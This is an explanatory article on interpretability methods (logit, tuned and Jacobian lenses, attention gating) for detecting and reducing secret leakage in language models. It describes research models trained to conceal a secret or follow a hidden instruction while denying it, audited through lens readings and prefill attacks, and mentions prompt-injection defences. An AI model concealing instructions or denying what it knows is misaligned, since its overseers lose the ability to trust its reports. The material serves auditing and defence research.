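# The Logit Lens and Attention Gating as Ways to Reduce Leakage in Language Models

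## What are the logit lens, attention gating and leakage?

The logit lens and attention gating are techniques for inspecting or changing the internal computation of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The logit lens turns an intermediate state of the model into a ranking of words, roughly those the model would predict if it stopped computing at that point. Attention gating weakens or switches off some of the routes that carry information from one part of a text to another. Both might help reduce leakage, which is information that should stay out of a model's output but that a reader can find there or infer from it.

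Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave language models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. When the word was "violin", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant", and about a woman who finds a bow, tightens the strings and plays. The word "violin" never appears in the story, but a copy of the same model, given only the story, named it on the first guess. Someone who wanted to prevent this leakage might use the logit lens to look for "violin" inside the model as it writes, and attention gating to block attention from the story to the word. Whether either would help depends on where information about the word goes inside the model.

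### From a token to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. Ordinary software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of many similar layers stacked in sequence.

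Suppose the prompt contains the sentence "Your secret word is violin". The model first looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers per vocabulary token. The row for "violin" becomes the starting vector at that token's position. (In practice the word may split into two tokens, but this doesn't change the explanation.) Some models also add information about word order at this stage, while others, such as the Llama models, add it in the attention step.

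The vector then passes up through the layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus the output of every layer below. For one layer:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The vector may have a few hundred entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Layers can only add to it, so whatever one layer adds stays until another layer adds something that cancels it. Researchers often say that a component "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the vector by a matrix, and "writes to" the stream when it adds a result back in.

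Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward layer. The attention block consists of many attention heads working in parallel, each of which copies a weighted mix of information from earlier positions to the current one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation. The head multiplies the current position's vector by one matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vector at every position up to and including the current one by another matrix to get a key for each. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by a constant, is that position's score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24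 and 0.09. Finally, the head computes a value vector for each position, adds the values together in proportion to their weights, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the result to the current position's stream.

In an attention head, queries and keys determine which positions the head copies from, and values determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues emphasise that these two computations are separable, which is why a gate can change one without changing the other.

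Next, the feed-forward layer expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function, shrinks the result to the original size and adds it to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues summarise a common account of this layer as a lookup table, in which some weights detect patterns in the incoming vector and others hold the vectors to add when a pattern appears. The layer processes each position separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states that, because of this design, the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions, and attention heads are the components that take in the states of earlier positions.

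The model processed "violin", the secret in the prompt, thousands of computations before it wrote that the woman in the story finds a bow. Any influence the word had on that sentence must have passed through attention at some point. Holtzman and West suspect that secrecy instructions themselves let the secret keep influencing the text, because a model has to attend to a word to avoid it.

The influence may not have come directly from the word, though. Heads in early layers can copy information about "violin" to other positions, such as the full stop at the end of the instruction, where heads in later layers can read it. Elhage and colleagues think the residual stream at one position commonly holds information about other tokens. And once the story contains "a stringed instrument", the model conditions on that phrase too, so the theme can carry over into later paragraphs. Blocking attention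 to the word itself may leave all of these other sources in place.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Softmax, which is also used in the attention heads, converts the logits into probabilities. Ferrando and colleagues note that because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, one can also calculate how much each head and feed-forward layer contributed directly to a particular logit, such as the one for "violin".

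A model can give "violin" a tiny probability at every step of the story while giving "bow" and "strings" high ones, because suppressing a word does not mathematically require suppressing related words.

### Reading with the lens, acting with a gate

The logit lens applies a model's final normalisation and unembedding to a residual vector from a middle layer, which produces a ranking of vocabulary tokens for that layer. Repeating this at each layer shows how a prediction takes shape. The technique dates from 2020 and needs no extra training. In the violin case, an investigator could check whether "violin" ranks high halfway up the stack even though the model never writes it. The readings deserve some caution because ordinary training doesn't require middle layers to produce vectors that the unembedding can decode. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023)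 found that the lens failed to produce plausible predictions on BLOOM and GPT Neo, two older open models. If "violin" ranks low, the concept may still be present in a form the lens misses.

The logit lens reads a model's internal states without changing the story the model writes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, therefore classes it as a technique for localising, or diagnosis, and puts techniques that change a model's behaviour in a separate class, steering. Researchers can use the lens in an intervention in two ways. They can use a reading to choose a target, such as the layer where "violin" first surfaces, and then alter that layer by other means. The survey reports this practice in work on multilingual models, where researchers project internal states onto the vocabulary to find the layers worth steering.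 They can also use the lens's unembedding matrix to find the direction in the residual stream associated with "violin", and subtract that direction from the residual stream vector. In both cases a second operation changes the output, so any fall in leakage is an effect of that operation as well as of the reading that guided it.

Attention gating changes how the model runs by multiplying or masking part of the attention computation so that it contributes less, or nothing, while the rest runs as usual. A key gate lowers how strongly heads attend to chosen tokens, such as "violin", before softmax normalises the weights. A head gate multiplies the whole output of one head, usually by a number between 0 and 1, whichever tokens the head was attending to. A module bypass, the coarsest version, skips a layer's entire attention block and keeps the rest of the layer. Engineers can set gates by hand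 or train them. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, trained key gates against prompt injection, a related problem in which an attacker plants instructions in outside material that the model processes, such as a web page. A gate near 1 leaves a head's attention to a class of tokens nearly unchanged, and a gate near 0 nearly removes it. In their example, one head keeps its attention to the user's request at full strength and cuts its attention to untrusted text to a tenth, while other heads can still process that text so that the model can summarise the page.

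That selectivity makes gating attractive but also hard, because a person or a training procedure has to choose which heads to gate and for which tokens. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the two models in that work, has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120 heads.

### Where leaked information comes from

Protected information can reach a model's output from its weights or from its prompt. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they can retain passages of the training text. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) gives the examples of people's addresses, which developers collect when they crawl the internet for training data, and patient records, which they use to fine-tune medical models. After deployment, a model may repeat this material to a user who never supplied it. Copyrighted text raises the same technical problem, but the harm falls on the copyright holder.

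The prompt is everything the model receives at the time of use. It includes the user's messages and usually a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the service's operator, who may want to keep them confidential. It may also include documents retrieved by a search tool, or the model's own hidden reasoning. Assistants that act on a user's behalf have calendars, credentials and health records in their prompts. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) shows that an outsider can sometimes infer secrets in the prompt from replies that never state them.

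Research has covered these sources very unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sort personal-data incidents into five types and count how many of 1,322 papers on AI privacy from 2016 to 2025 address each. Of these papers, 92% were about training-data memorisation or the cryptographic protection of chats against a careless or compromised provider. The remaining 8% or so covered the other three types: leakage of context through a model's inputs and outputs, inference of personal attributes from innocuous data, and the assembly of scattered public facts about a person. The scheme also includes incidents that no technique inside the model can prevent. If chat transcripts leak through a breach at the provider, for example, the model isn't involved, so there is no attention path to gate.

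For gating, information in the prompt differs from information in the weights mostly in its location. "Violin" sits at a known position in the prompt, and a key gate can target that position directly. A memorised address has no such position because it is stored in the weights, quite possibly in feed-forward layers that an attention gate does not touch. Attention carries the cue, such as the opening words of the document that contained the address. Gating might stop the model from reciting the passage, but the passage would still be in the weights.

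### Literal and thematic leaks

In a literal leak, the protected word, number or passage itself appears in the output. Examples include a chatbot reciting its system prompt on request and a generated letter containing a real person's address. Software can often catch these leaks by searching the output for the protected string. In a thematic leak, the protected item never appears, but a reader can infer it from the output's topic or imagery. The violin story is an example, and a filter that searches for "violin" would miss it.

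The idea of a thematic leak builds on semantic leakage, a term Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*. They gave GPT-4o the opening "He likes yellow. He works as a" and it continued with "school bus driver". The colour influenced the answer even though it has no bearing on a man's job. To measure the effect, they wrote 109 prompts that each contained an irrelevant concept and paired each with a control prompt that lacked it, such as "His favorite food is" with and without a preceding sentence about liking koalas. They checked which of the two continuations was closer in meaning to the concept. Without semantic leakage, each would be closer about half the time. Across 13 models and three automatic measures of similarity, the continuation of the prompt with the concept was closer between 61.2% and 85.5% of the time. Llama models with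 instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, generally leaked more than the versions without it.

Nobody had asked those models to keep anything secret, so the experiment concerns a general habit of text generation rather than a failure of confidentiality. The habit causes a thematic leak, in the sense used here, when somebody wants to protect the concept. Such leaks are hard to remove, probably because the same associations that put strings and a bow into the story also help a model write a coherent story about anything.

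### Ablation, patching and probes

Before gating a head, an investigator needs evidence that the head matters. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average value, to see what changes. If removing a head makes the instruments disappear from the story, that head helped put them there. Activation patching replaces an internal value from one run with the value from another. For example, if two prompts differ only in the secret word, "violin" or "cactus", an investigator can copy a single head's output from the cactus run into the violin run and see whether the story becomes more about deserts.

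A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to detect a concept in a model's internal vectors. In this case, the training data might be vectors from many runs with and without "violin" as the secret. Unlike the logit lens, a probe needs labelled examples, but it can detect a concept that has no single vocabulary token. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers therefore often follow a probe with ablation or patching.

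Those tests also have weaknesses. Ferrando and colleagues warn that setting a component to zero can push a model into internal states it never reaches in normal use, and that later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, so an important head can look unnecessary. The warning also applies to gating, because setting a head's gate to zero is mathematically the same as zero-ablating the head. A gate meant to prevent leaks must also stay closed during normal use, whereas an ablated head is restored after the test.

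## How does the logit lens read intermediate predictions?

The logit lens takes the last step of an ordinary prediction and applies it early. For one position in the text and one layer ℓ, it computes:

logits at layer ℓ = W_U · Norm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream vector after layer ℓ, Norm is the model's final normalisation, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector, so a token scores high when the vector points in much the same direction as its row. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

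The formula can give sensible results because the final vector equals h_ℓ plus whatever the later layers add. Nora Belrose and colleagues describe a logit lens reading as the full computation with those later additions set to zero, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, which proposes a correction to the lens. The reading is exact at the last layer because no later layers remain. Halfway through a 48-layer model, the reading leaves out what the remaining 24 layers add, so its accuracy depends on how much those layers change the prediction.

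### A worked example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a residual stream of two numbers. Its unembedding rows are (2, 0) for "violin", (0, 2) for "table" and (1, 1) for "the". The prompt contains the secret "violin", and the model is about to write "table". The example leaves out normalisation to keep the arithmetic short.

After a middle layer, the vector at the current position is (1.5, 0.5). The logit for "violin" is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 3, and the same calculation gives 1 for "table" and 2 for "the". After a late layer the vector is (0.2, 1.4), and the order changes:

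| Token | Middle logit | Middle probability | Late logit | Late probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| violin | 3.0 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| table | 1.0 | 0.09 | 2.8 | 0.72 |
| the | 2.0 | 0.24 | 1.6 | 0.22 |

The layers between the two readings added (−1.3, 0.9) to the vector, which lowered the logit for "violin" by 2.6 and raised the logit for "table" by 1.8. The secret has the highest logit in the middle of the stack and the lowest at the end, so someone who saw only the output would have little reason to suspect it.

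A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and a secret word that the model doesn't output may not rank first at any layer. Someone who already knows the word can track its rank across layers instead. If "violin" rose from 30,000th place to 40th halfway through the layers and then fell back, that would be informative even though it never ranked first.

### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, and applied it to the largest version of GPT-2 as the model predicted the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. This version has 48 layers and a residual vector of 1,600 numbers.

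The top guesses in the very early layers were often nonsense. In later layers they tended to be words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, which the remaining layers refined. Some tokens skipped one or more of these phases. After "model with 175", the top guess at some layers was "million", and the final top guess was a comma (the real text continues with "billion"). By the middle layers, the final top guess usually ranked high already, even when another token ranked above it.

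In another of the post's examples, GPT-2 read a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice. It correctly predicted the second "plasma", but at the position where it made the prediction, the word ranked low until the last few layers. The model had evidently kept enough information about the word to copy it. At the position of the first "plasma", the word stayed unusually well ranked through the layers. So a search for a secret at the position where a model is writing its story could miss a word that late attention heads have yet to copy from the prompt.

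The logit lens would return unreadable output from the middle layers if a network rotated its vector at every layer, which it could do without changing its predictions. The post offers two reasons why GPT-2 mostly doesn't do this. First, each layer adds to the stream, so leaving the vector roughly as it was is easy to learn. Second, weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both are reasons to expect a tendency, but they don't guarantee it for any particular model or layer.

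### Why early layers read badly

When the logit lens reads an earlier layer, it leaves out more of what later layers add, and those additions don't average to zero. If the upper layers always add roughly the same large vector, the model can come to rely on it. Leaving that vector out then gives the unembedding a kind of input it never normally receives.

The meaning of the numbers also shifts with depth, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. They compared how the entries of the residual vector vary together at each layer of Pythia 12B, an open research model, and found that layers resembled each other less the further apart they were. A few entries also had very large variance, and these entries differed between layers. In the toy model, drift could mean that an early layer stores its two numbers in the opposite order. The state that should read as "violin" would then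 be (0.5, 1.5), and the lens would wrongly give "table" a logit of 3 and "violin" a logit of 1, even though the information in the state was intact.

Errors of this kind can also produce false alarms. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top lens reading in more than half the layers was often just the input token at that position. If an investigator reads the position where the prompt contains "violin" and finds "violin", the lens may only be echoing the prompt. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also favoured some vocabulary items regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by comparing the lens's average prediction over many texts with the average final prediction. The two differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure, despite the models' very different sizes. A sensible control is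 therefore to run the same prompt with another secret and check whether "violin" still ranks high.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' correction, the tuned lens, adjusts the middle vector before unembedding it:

tuned lens logits at layer ℓ = W_U · Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Each layer ℓ has its own affine map, which consists of a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ. The matrix converts information from the form used in layer ℓ to the form used in the final layer, and the vector substitutes for what the later layers usually add. In the toy model with the reversed numbers, a matrix that swaps them back would be enough.

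Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ. It minimises the difference between the lens's predicted probability distribution and the model's final one, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each map starts as the identity, which leaves the vector as it is. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 65 million in total. A full set of maps took under an hour to train on one machine with eight A40 graphics processors.

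On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth and was much less biased. It worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens had failed. For Vicuna, a chat model made from the LLaMA 13B base model, maps trained on LLaMA worked nearly as well as maps trained on Vicuna itself. To check that the lens relied on information the model uses, Belrose and colleagues found the residual stream directions that most affected the lens's reading, then removed each one from the model's states. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89.

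They also used the lens to detect prompt injection, by checking whether the predictions looked abnormal from layer to layer. It separated attacked from normal prompts perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But an existing method that uses the raw vectors of one middle layer, without translating them into words, did at least as well on eight of the nine. The translation is therefore unnecessary for detection, though a person needs it to know what the model is representing.

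The tuned lens can miss secrets because it is trained to match the model's final prediction. Suppose the toy model always writes "table" after reaching the middle state (1.5, 0.5). The map that best matches that prediction turns the state into something like (0.2, 1.4). Training would reward the lens for this change, even though it removes the "violin" reading that the investigator is looking for.

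### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic proposed a different correction, the Jacobian lens. *A global workspace in language models* (6 July 2026) presents it to general readers, and Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) gives the technical account. The titles refer to a larger claim, that the concepts this lens can read act as a shared working memory, but the lens can be useful even if that claim is wrong.

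A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it gives, for a tiny change in each entry of the vector at layer ℓ, the resulting change in each entry of the final vector. Gurnee and colleagues average this table over many prompts, over positions in each prompt, and over the effects on the same position and all later ones. They apply the averaged matrix, J_ℓ, before the usual last steps:

Jacobian lens logits at layer ℓ = W_U · Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

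*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that this method is the ordinary logit lens when J_ℓ is the identity matrix. The averaging is meant to remove what is peculiar to any one prompt. The result is a list of words that a given internal state tends to make the model more likely to say, now or later.

The method estimates the matrix from the model's own gradients, so it has no training objective. The standard recipe uses 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens, far less text than the tuned lens needs, but each sequence requires one backward pass (the calculation that traces effects back through the network) for every entry of the residual vector. If the vector has 5,120 entries, the recipe takes about five million backward passes. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten sequences were enough to beat both older lenses. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at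 Anthropic's request, Neel Nanda reports fitting a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight H200 processors.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts for which the model had to work out a concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They checked how high each lens ranked this hidden concept at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two (chains of facts and word associations) and substantial on the other four (translation, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typing errors). The tuned lens came last, and on associations and poetry it recovered almost none of the hidden concepts.

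One of their examples compares the three lenses on a question whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but it produced only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onwards and never ranked "Mars" first. The researchers also found that in roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its constant b_ℓ, which is the same for every input. A lens can therefore score well at predicting the model's output from an early layer without using any information in that layer.

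The Jacobian lens also reads the earliest layers poorly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, reports that the lens is most informative in Sonnet 4.5 between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Below that range the readings are noisy, and above it they become predictions of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack concepts of this kind or hold them in a form that the lens can't read.

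Nanda explains the Jacobian's advantage over the tuned lens by what each method measures. The tuned lens is a fitted map that predicts where the computation will end up, so it includes everything that usually follows from a concept. A Jacobian measures the effect of a nudge too small to set off much further computation. This distinction is less sharp than it seems, because *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout. If middle states followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a standard theorem would make the average Jacobian equal to an ordinary least-squares fit to the same target. Differences between the two would have to come from non-Gaussian states or from fitting to different targets.

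The tuned lens targets the next-token prediction, while the Jacobian lens also includes effects on later tokens. Nanda notes that in Anthropic's comparisons, versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position only slightly outperformed the logit lens, so most of the measured gain seems to come from including effects on later tokens. Including these effects suits the violin case, since the secret may affect a sentence well after the position where the lens detects it.

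### The failed replication on GPT-2

An independent test posted online in 2026 found no such advantage on GPT-2. The tester, a self-described beginner, fitted Jacobian lenses to the small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million) versions and measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one, and the two lenses nearly tied at the remaining layer. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 did not change the result.

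The choice of metric explains most of this. When Gurnee and colleagues scored the lenses on next-token agreement in Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens came last, as it had in GPT-2, and was behind even the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network. They consider this desirable, because the lens can show "Mars" while the model is about to write "red", and the metric counts that as a miss.

A second result fits the metric explanation less well. The GPT-2 tester also measured how well each lens predicted the five tokens after the next one. The Jacobian lens did worse at every distance, although it includes later positions by design. This may be because the exact words of a text differ from the concepts behind them, and a lens averaged over all later positions would not necessarily be good at predicting the nearest five.

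The GPT-2 test can't settle the point, because it never looked for hidden concepts, which is where Anthropic reports the advantage.

Model size may also matter. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves the Jacobian lens less to correct, and small models can do less multi-step reasoning in a single pass, so they have fewer hidden intermediate concepts to find. But the gap between the two lenses did not close from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, and two sizes are too few to show a trend. Another engineer, who also found the Jacobian lens behind on GPT-2 medium, traced the problem to a few dominant directions that favoured grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J_ℓ restored the score. Some of that recovery is automatic because the change moves the Jacobian lens towards the logit lens, but at layer 12 the mixture scored slightly higher than the logit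 lens (0.294 against 0.275).

Results on larger open models are mixed. Nanda and two junior colleagues repeated the hidden-concept tests on Qwen 3.6 27B. The translation and typing-error results replicated, and Nanda counts the association test as a success despite its poor scores. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of experimenter error or because the model is weaker. In *J-space, open models*, Elie found that even a model with 1.7 billion parameters has the distinct blocks of layers that Anthropic described. However, an AI agent ran most of those experiments, and the presence of the blocks doesn't show that the readings are better. So far, the advantage is well supported on Anthropic's models, partly supported on Qwen and unproven on models as small as GPT-2.

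### Other variants

Most other lenses also change the vector before the unembedding. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) groups the tuned lens, Jump to Conclusions and Patchscopes as learned affine corrections. The R-lens, a variant of the Jacobian lens, changes the backward pass so that errors build up less. According to *U-Space* (2026), it reads earlier layers more cleanly.

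The choice of lens doesn't always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which used lens readings to compare open and closed models, replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 yes-or-no questions and found no significant change in its results. This was an exploratory check with a single training run. Gurnee and colleagues call the logit lens very useful in practice and found that it captures much of the same content in the later part of the network.

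### What a reading can miss

All three main lenses rank single tokens, so they can at best show pieces of a home address, a phone number or a paragraph of a novel. Nanda gives the example of a model that splits numbers into digits. It may well represent twenty-two as a single concept, but its vocabulary has no entry for it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the Jacobian lens to longer expressions. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides a "template lens" for Qwen 3.6 27B with 13,731 entries, including phrases. This lens can only rank phrases that someone has added to its list.

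The vocabulary also limits which ideas a lens can show. In Qwen, Nanda's group found Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" on ambiguous sentences, such as the opening lines of poems. Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies represent something similar but have no single token for it. A thematic leak may also depend on a concept without a single token of its own, such as an instrument held under the chin, even if "violin" doesn't rank high.

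A lens can also turn up words by chance. In a model with 80 layers, a 500-token story yields 40,000 rankings, and someone who searches them all for anything related to music will probably find something. Gurnee and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing the concept and position before they looked. Nanda expects many false positives in real investigations and recommends the Jacobian lens more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

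Even a correct reading, like a successful probe, doesn't establish that the model uses the word. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, while information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list. Gurnee and colleagues observed the second case when they gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective next and asked it to predict the next word. It answered "unacceptable", a suitable adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the Jacobian lens readings. When they asked which part of speech would come next, adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model had used the part of speech both times, but the lens showed it only when the model had to name it.

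## Does telling a model to keep a secret remove it?

The usual way to stop a model from revealing something is to tell it not to. This takes almost no effort and needs no access to the model's internals, so gating is only worth using if it prevents leaks that an instruction doesn't. Instructions mostly keep the forbidden word out of the text, but the model may still represent the secret internally, and a reader may still be able to infer it. Researchers have mostly studied these two possibilities on different models.

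### What stays inside the model

Psychologists have found that people who are told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They wrote 136 prompts covering 17 concepts and made five versions of each, for 680 prompts. One prompt's plain version was "Describe an arctic environment." The other four added a line that asked for a white bear, banned any mention of a white bear, banned "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", or banned something unrelated, such as flowers.

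They then trained linear probes to detect each concept at every layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the vectors averaged over all token positions, the score at layer 1 was 0.79 when the prompt banned the concept by name and 0.16 when the prompt left it out. Averaged across layers, the score was 0.77 for prompts that asked for the concept, 0.55 for prompts that banned it by description only, and 0.14 for prompts without it. The order was the same in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. A banned concept was therefore easier to detect than an absent one but generally harder to detect than a requested one, whereas a true white bear effect would make the banned concept the easiest to detect.

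These scores partly reflect the prompt itself, because the averages include the prompt's own tokens and a probe can simply detect "white bear" in the instruction "do not mention white bear". The ban by description is a better test, though it still describes a white bear. When the probes read only the last position, the effect of the ban by name peaked at layer 3 (0.67 against 0.39) and shrank in deeper layers.

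Measurements taken on the text that a model writes avoid this problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told models to write a sentence without thinking about an unrelated word. The models represented the word less strongly than when told to think about it, but still above baseline. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) used 99 unrelated words as the baseline and found the same result in later layers, where the logit lens also works best. Telling a model not to think about a word differs from telling it not to reveal the word, but these results make it likely that a secret stays active while the model writes about something else.

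On average, Llama's heads attended slightly less to the concept's words under a ban than when the model was asked for the concept. A few heads in the middle layers did the opposite. Head 4 in layer 14, for example, gave those words about 7 percentage points more of its attention under the ban. This makes it a candidate for gating, but its attention pattern doesn't show what it contributes to the text. Measuring that contribution requires ablation, which other researchers have tried on heads that amplify forbidden words.

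### Did the ban change the text?

Llama named the concept in 48% of outputs when asked to include it, in 10% when the prompt didn't mention it, and in none when the prompt banned it. The zero may be an artefact, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that named the concept from their analyses of the ban. Their results for prompts that banned the concept by name cover 375 outputs instead of 408. If all 33 missing outputs were excluded for naming the concept, Llama named it in about 8% of outputs under that ban, slightly less than the 10% without a ban.

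The test for thematic leaks measured how close in meaning each output was to the concept. The average score was 0.285 under the ban and 0.273 without the concept. The difference of 0.012 is statistically significant but small (d = 0.23, or about a quarter of a standard deviation). Asking for the concept raised the score by ten times as much. The increase under the ban was larger for some concepts, including "knife", "password" and "self-harm". When told not to mention self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

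In another comparison by Ramnauth and Scassellati, however, text written under a ban on flowers scored 0.297, slightly closer to the white bear than text written under a ban on the white bear. Perhaps any prohibition shifts the text a little. Excluding outputs that named the concept would also lower the score for the white bear ban. Either way, 0.012 is weak evidence of a leak, and it is correlational, since they never removed the internal representation to see whether the text changed.

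In the master's thesis *Mechanistic Auditing of Privacy Retention in LLM Summarization*, Begum (2026) tested removing identity information from the internal states of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models summarised news articles and replaced a person's name with the placeholder [PERSON]. When a model wrote the placeholder, Begum could still recover the person's identity from its internal state with a linear method. Removing the identity signal from that state didn't impair the model's ability to write [PERSON]. When the task required the real name, the same removal made the model much worse at predicting it, so the operation had removed the right information.

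The identity was therefore present at that point, but the model didn't need it. This is encouraging for gating, because it may be possible to remove a secret without hurting performance on the task. It is also a warning about the lens, since a name can be easy to read inside a model that is about to write a safe placeholder. But the test covers only the placeholder, and the rest of a summary may still describe a person precisely enough to identify them.

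### What a lens finds in models trained to conceal

A model can also learn a secret in training rather than from the prompt. In 2025 researchers built three kinds of model that conceal something and tested whether the logit lens could expose it. The first two are based on Gemma 2 9B. One gives hints about a secret word in a guessing game but refuses to say it, and the other answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. The third, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follows a second instruction encoded in the user's message and conceals that it is doing so.

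A smaller model, the auditor, read one exchange and guessed the secret. Sometimes it was also given a list of words from the logit lens or output from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that splits an internal vector into many features, few of them active at once, which researchers can label with short descriptions. In the table, the figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses. The figures for the hidden instruction are similarity scores out of 100 for the best of five guesses.

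| What the auditor had | Secret word | User's gender | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exchange only | 42 | 52 | 24 |
| … plus logit lens words | 84 | 68 | 19 |
| … plus autoencoder descriptions | 62 | 85 | 20 |
| Direct demand only | 1 | 50 | 13 |
| … plus logit lens words | 4 | 66 | 21 |
| … plus autoencoder descriptions | 1 | 87 | 26 |
| … plus prefilled answer | 4 | 95 | 96 |

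The lens doubled the auditor's success on the secret word while the model was giving hints. As a control, the researchers gave the auditor lens words from the original Gemma, which had no secret, and success fell to 19%. The useful signal therefore came from the trained secret, and irrelevant lens words misled the auditor. A list of single tokens poorly describes a hidden instruction, such as answering as a limerick or alternating between capitals and lower case. On that task, the lens lowered the auditor's score for ordinary exchanges.

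When the auditor's prompts demanded the secret word outright, the lens hardly helped (4%). The researchers think this is because a model can refuse without retrieving the secret, so the word is active in only a fraction of runs. A lens shows what a model is representing at that moment, which may be much less than it knows. In an earlier version of the experiment, the training data contained no unrelated conversations, so the models' internal states were always biased towards the secret and the lens looked unrealistically good.

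The best method overall was the prefill attack, in which someone writes the first few words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. It needs no access to the model's internals. It scored above 95 on the gender and the hidden instruction but failed on the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed. An investigator who wants to know whether a model holds a secret should probably try a prefill attack before fitting a lens.

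### What readers infer from stories

Holtzman and West, whose experiment produced the violin story, measured how much of a prompted secret a reader can pick up. In their main test, a model read two stories written with different secrets and picked the one whose secret was, for example, "violin". Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They used 15 secret words and seven models, and each model read its own stories. They also gave the reader up to 20 attempts to name the word from a single story.

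| Model | Told not to reveal (% correct) | Told to actively hide (% correct) | Exact word named, of 30, when told not to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 27 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78 | 25 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78 | 48 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71 | 26 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 64 | 30 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45 | 21 | 0 |
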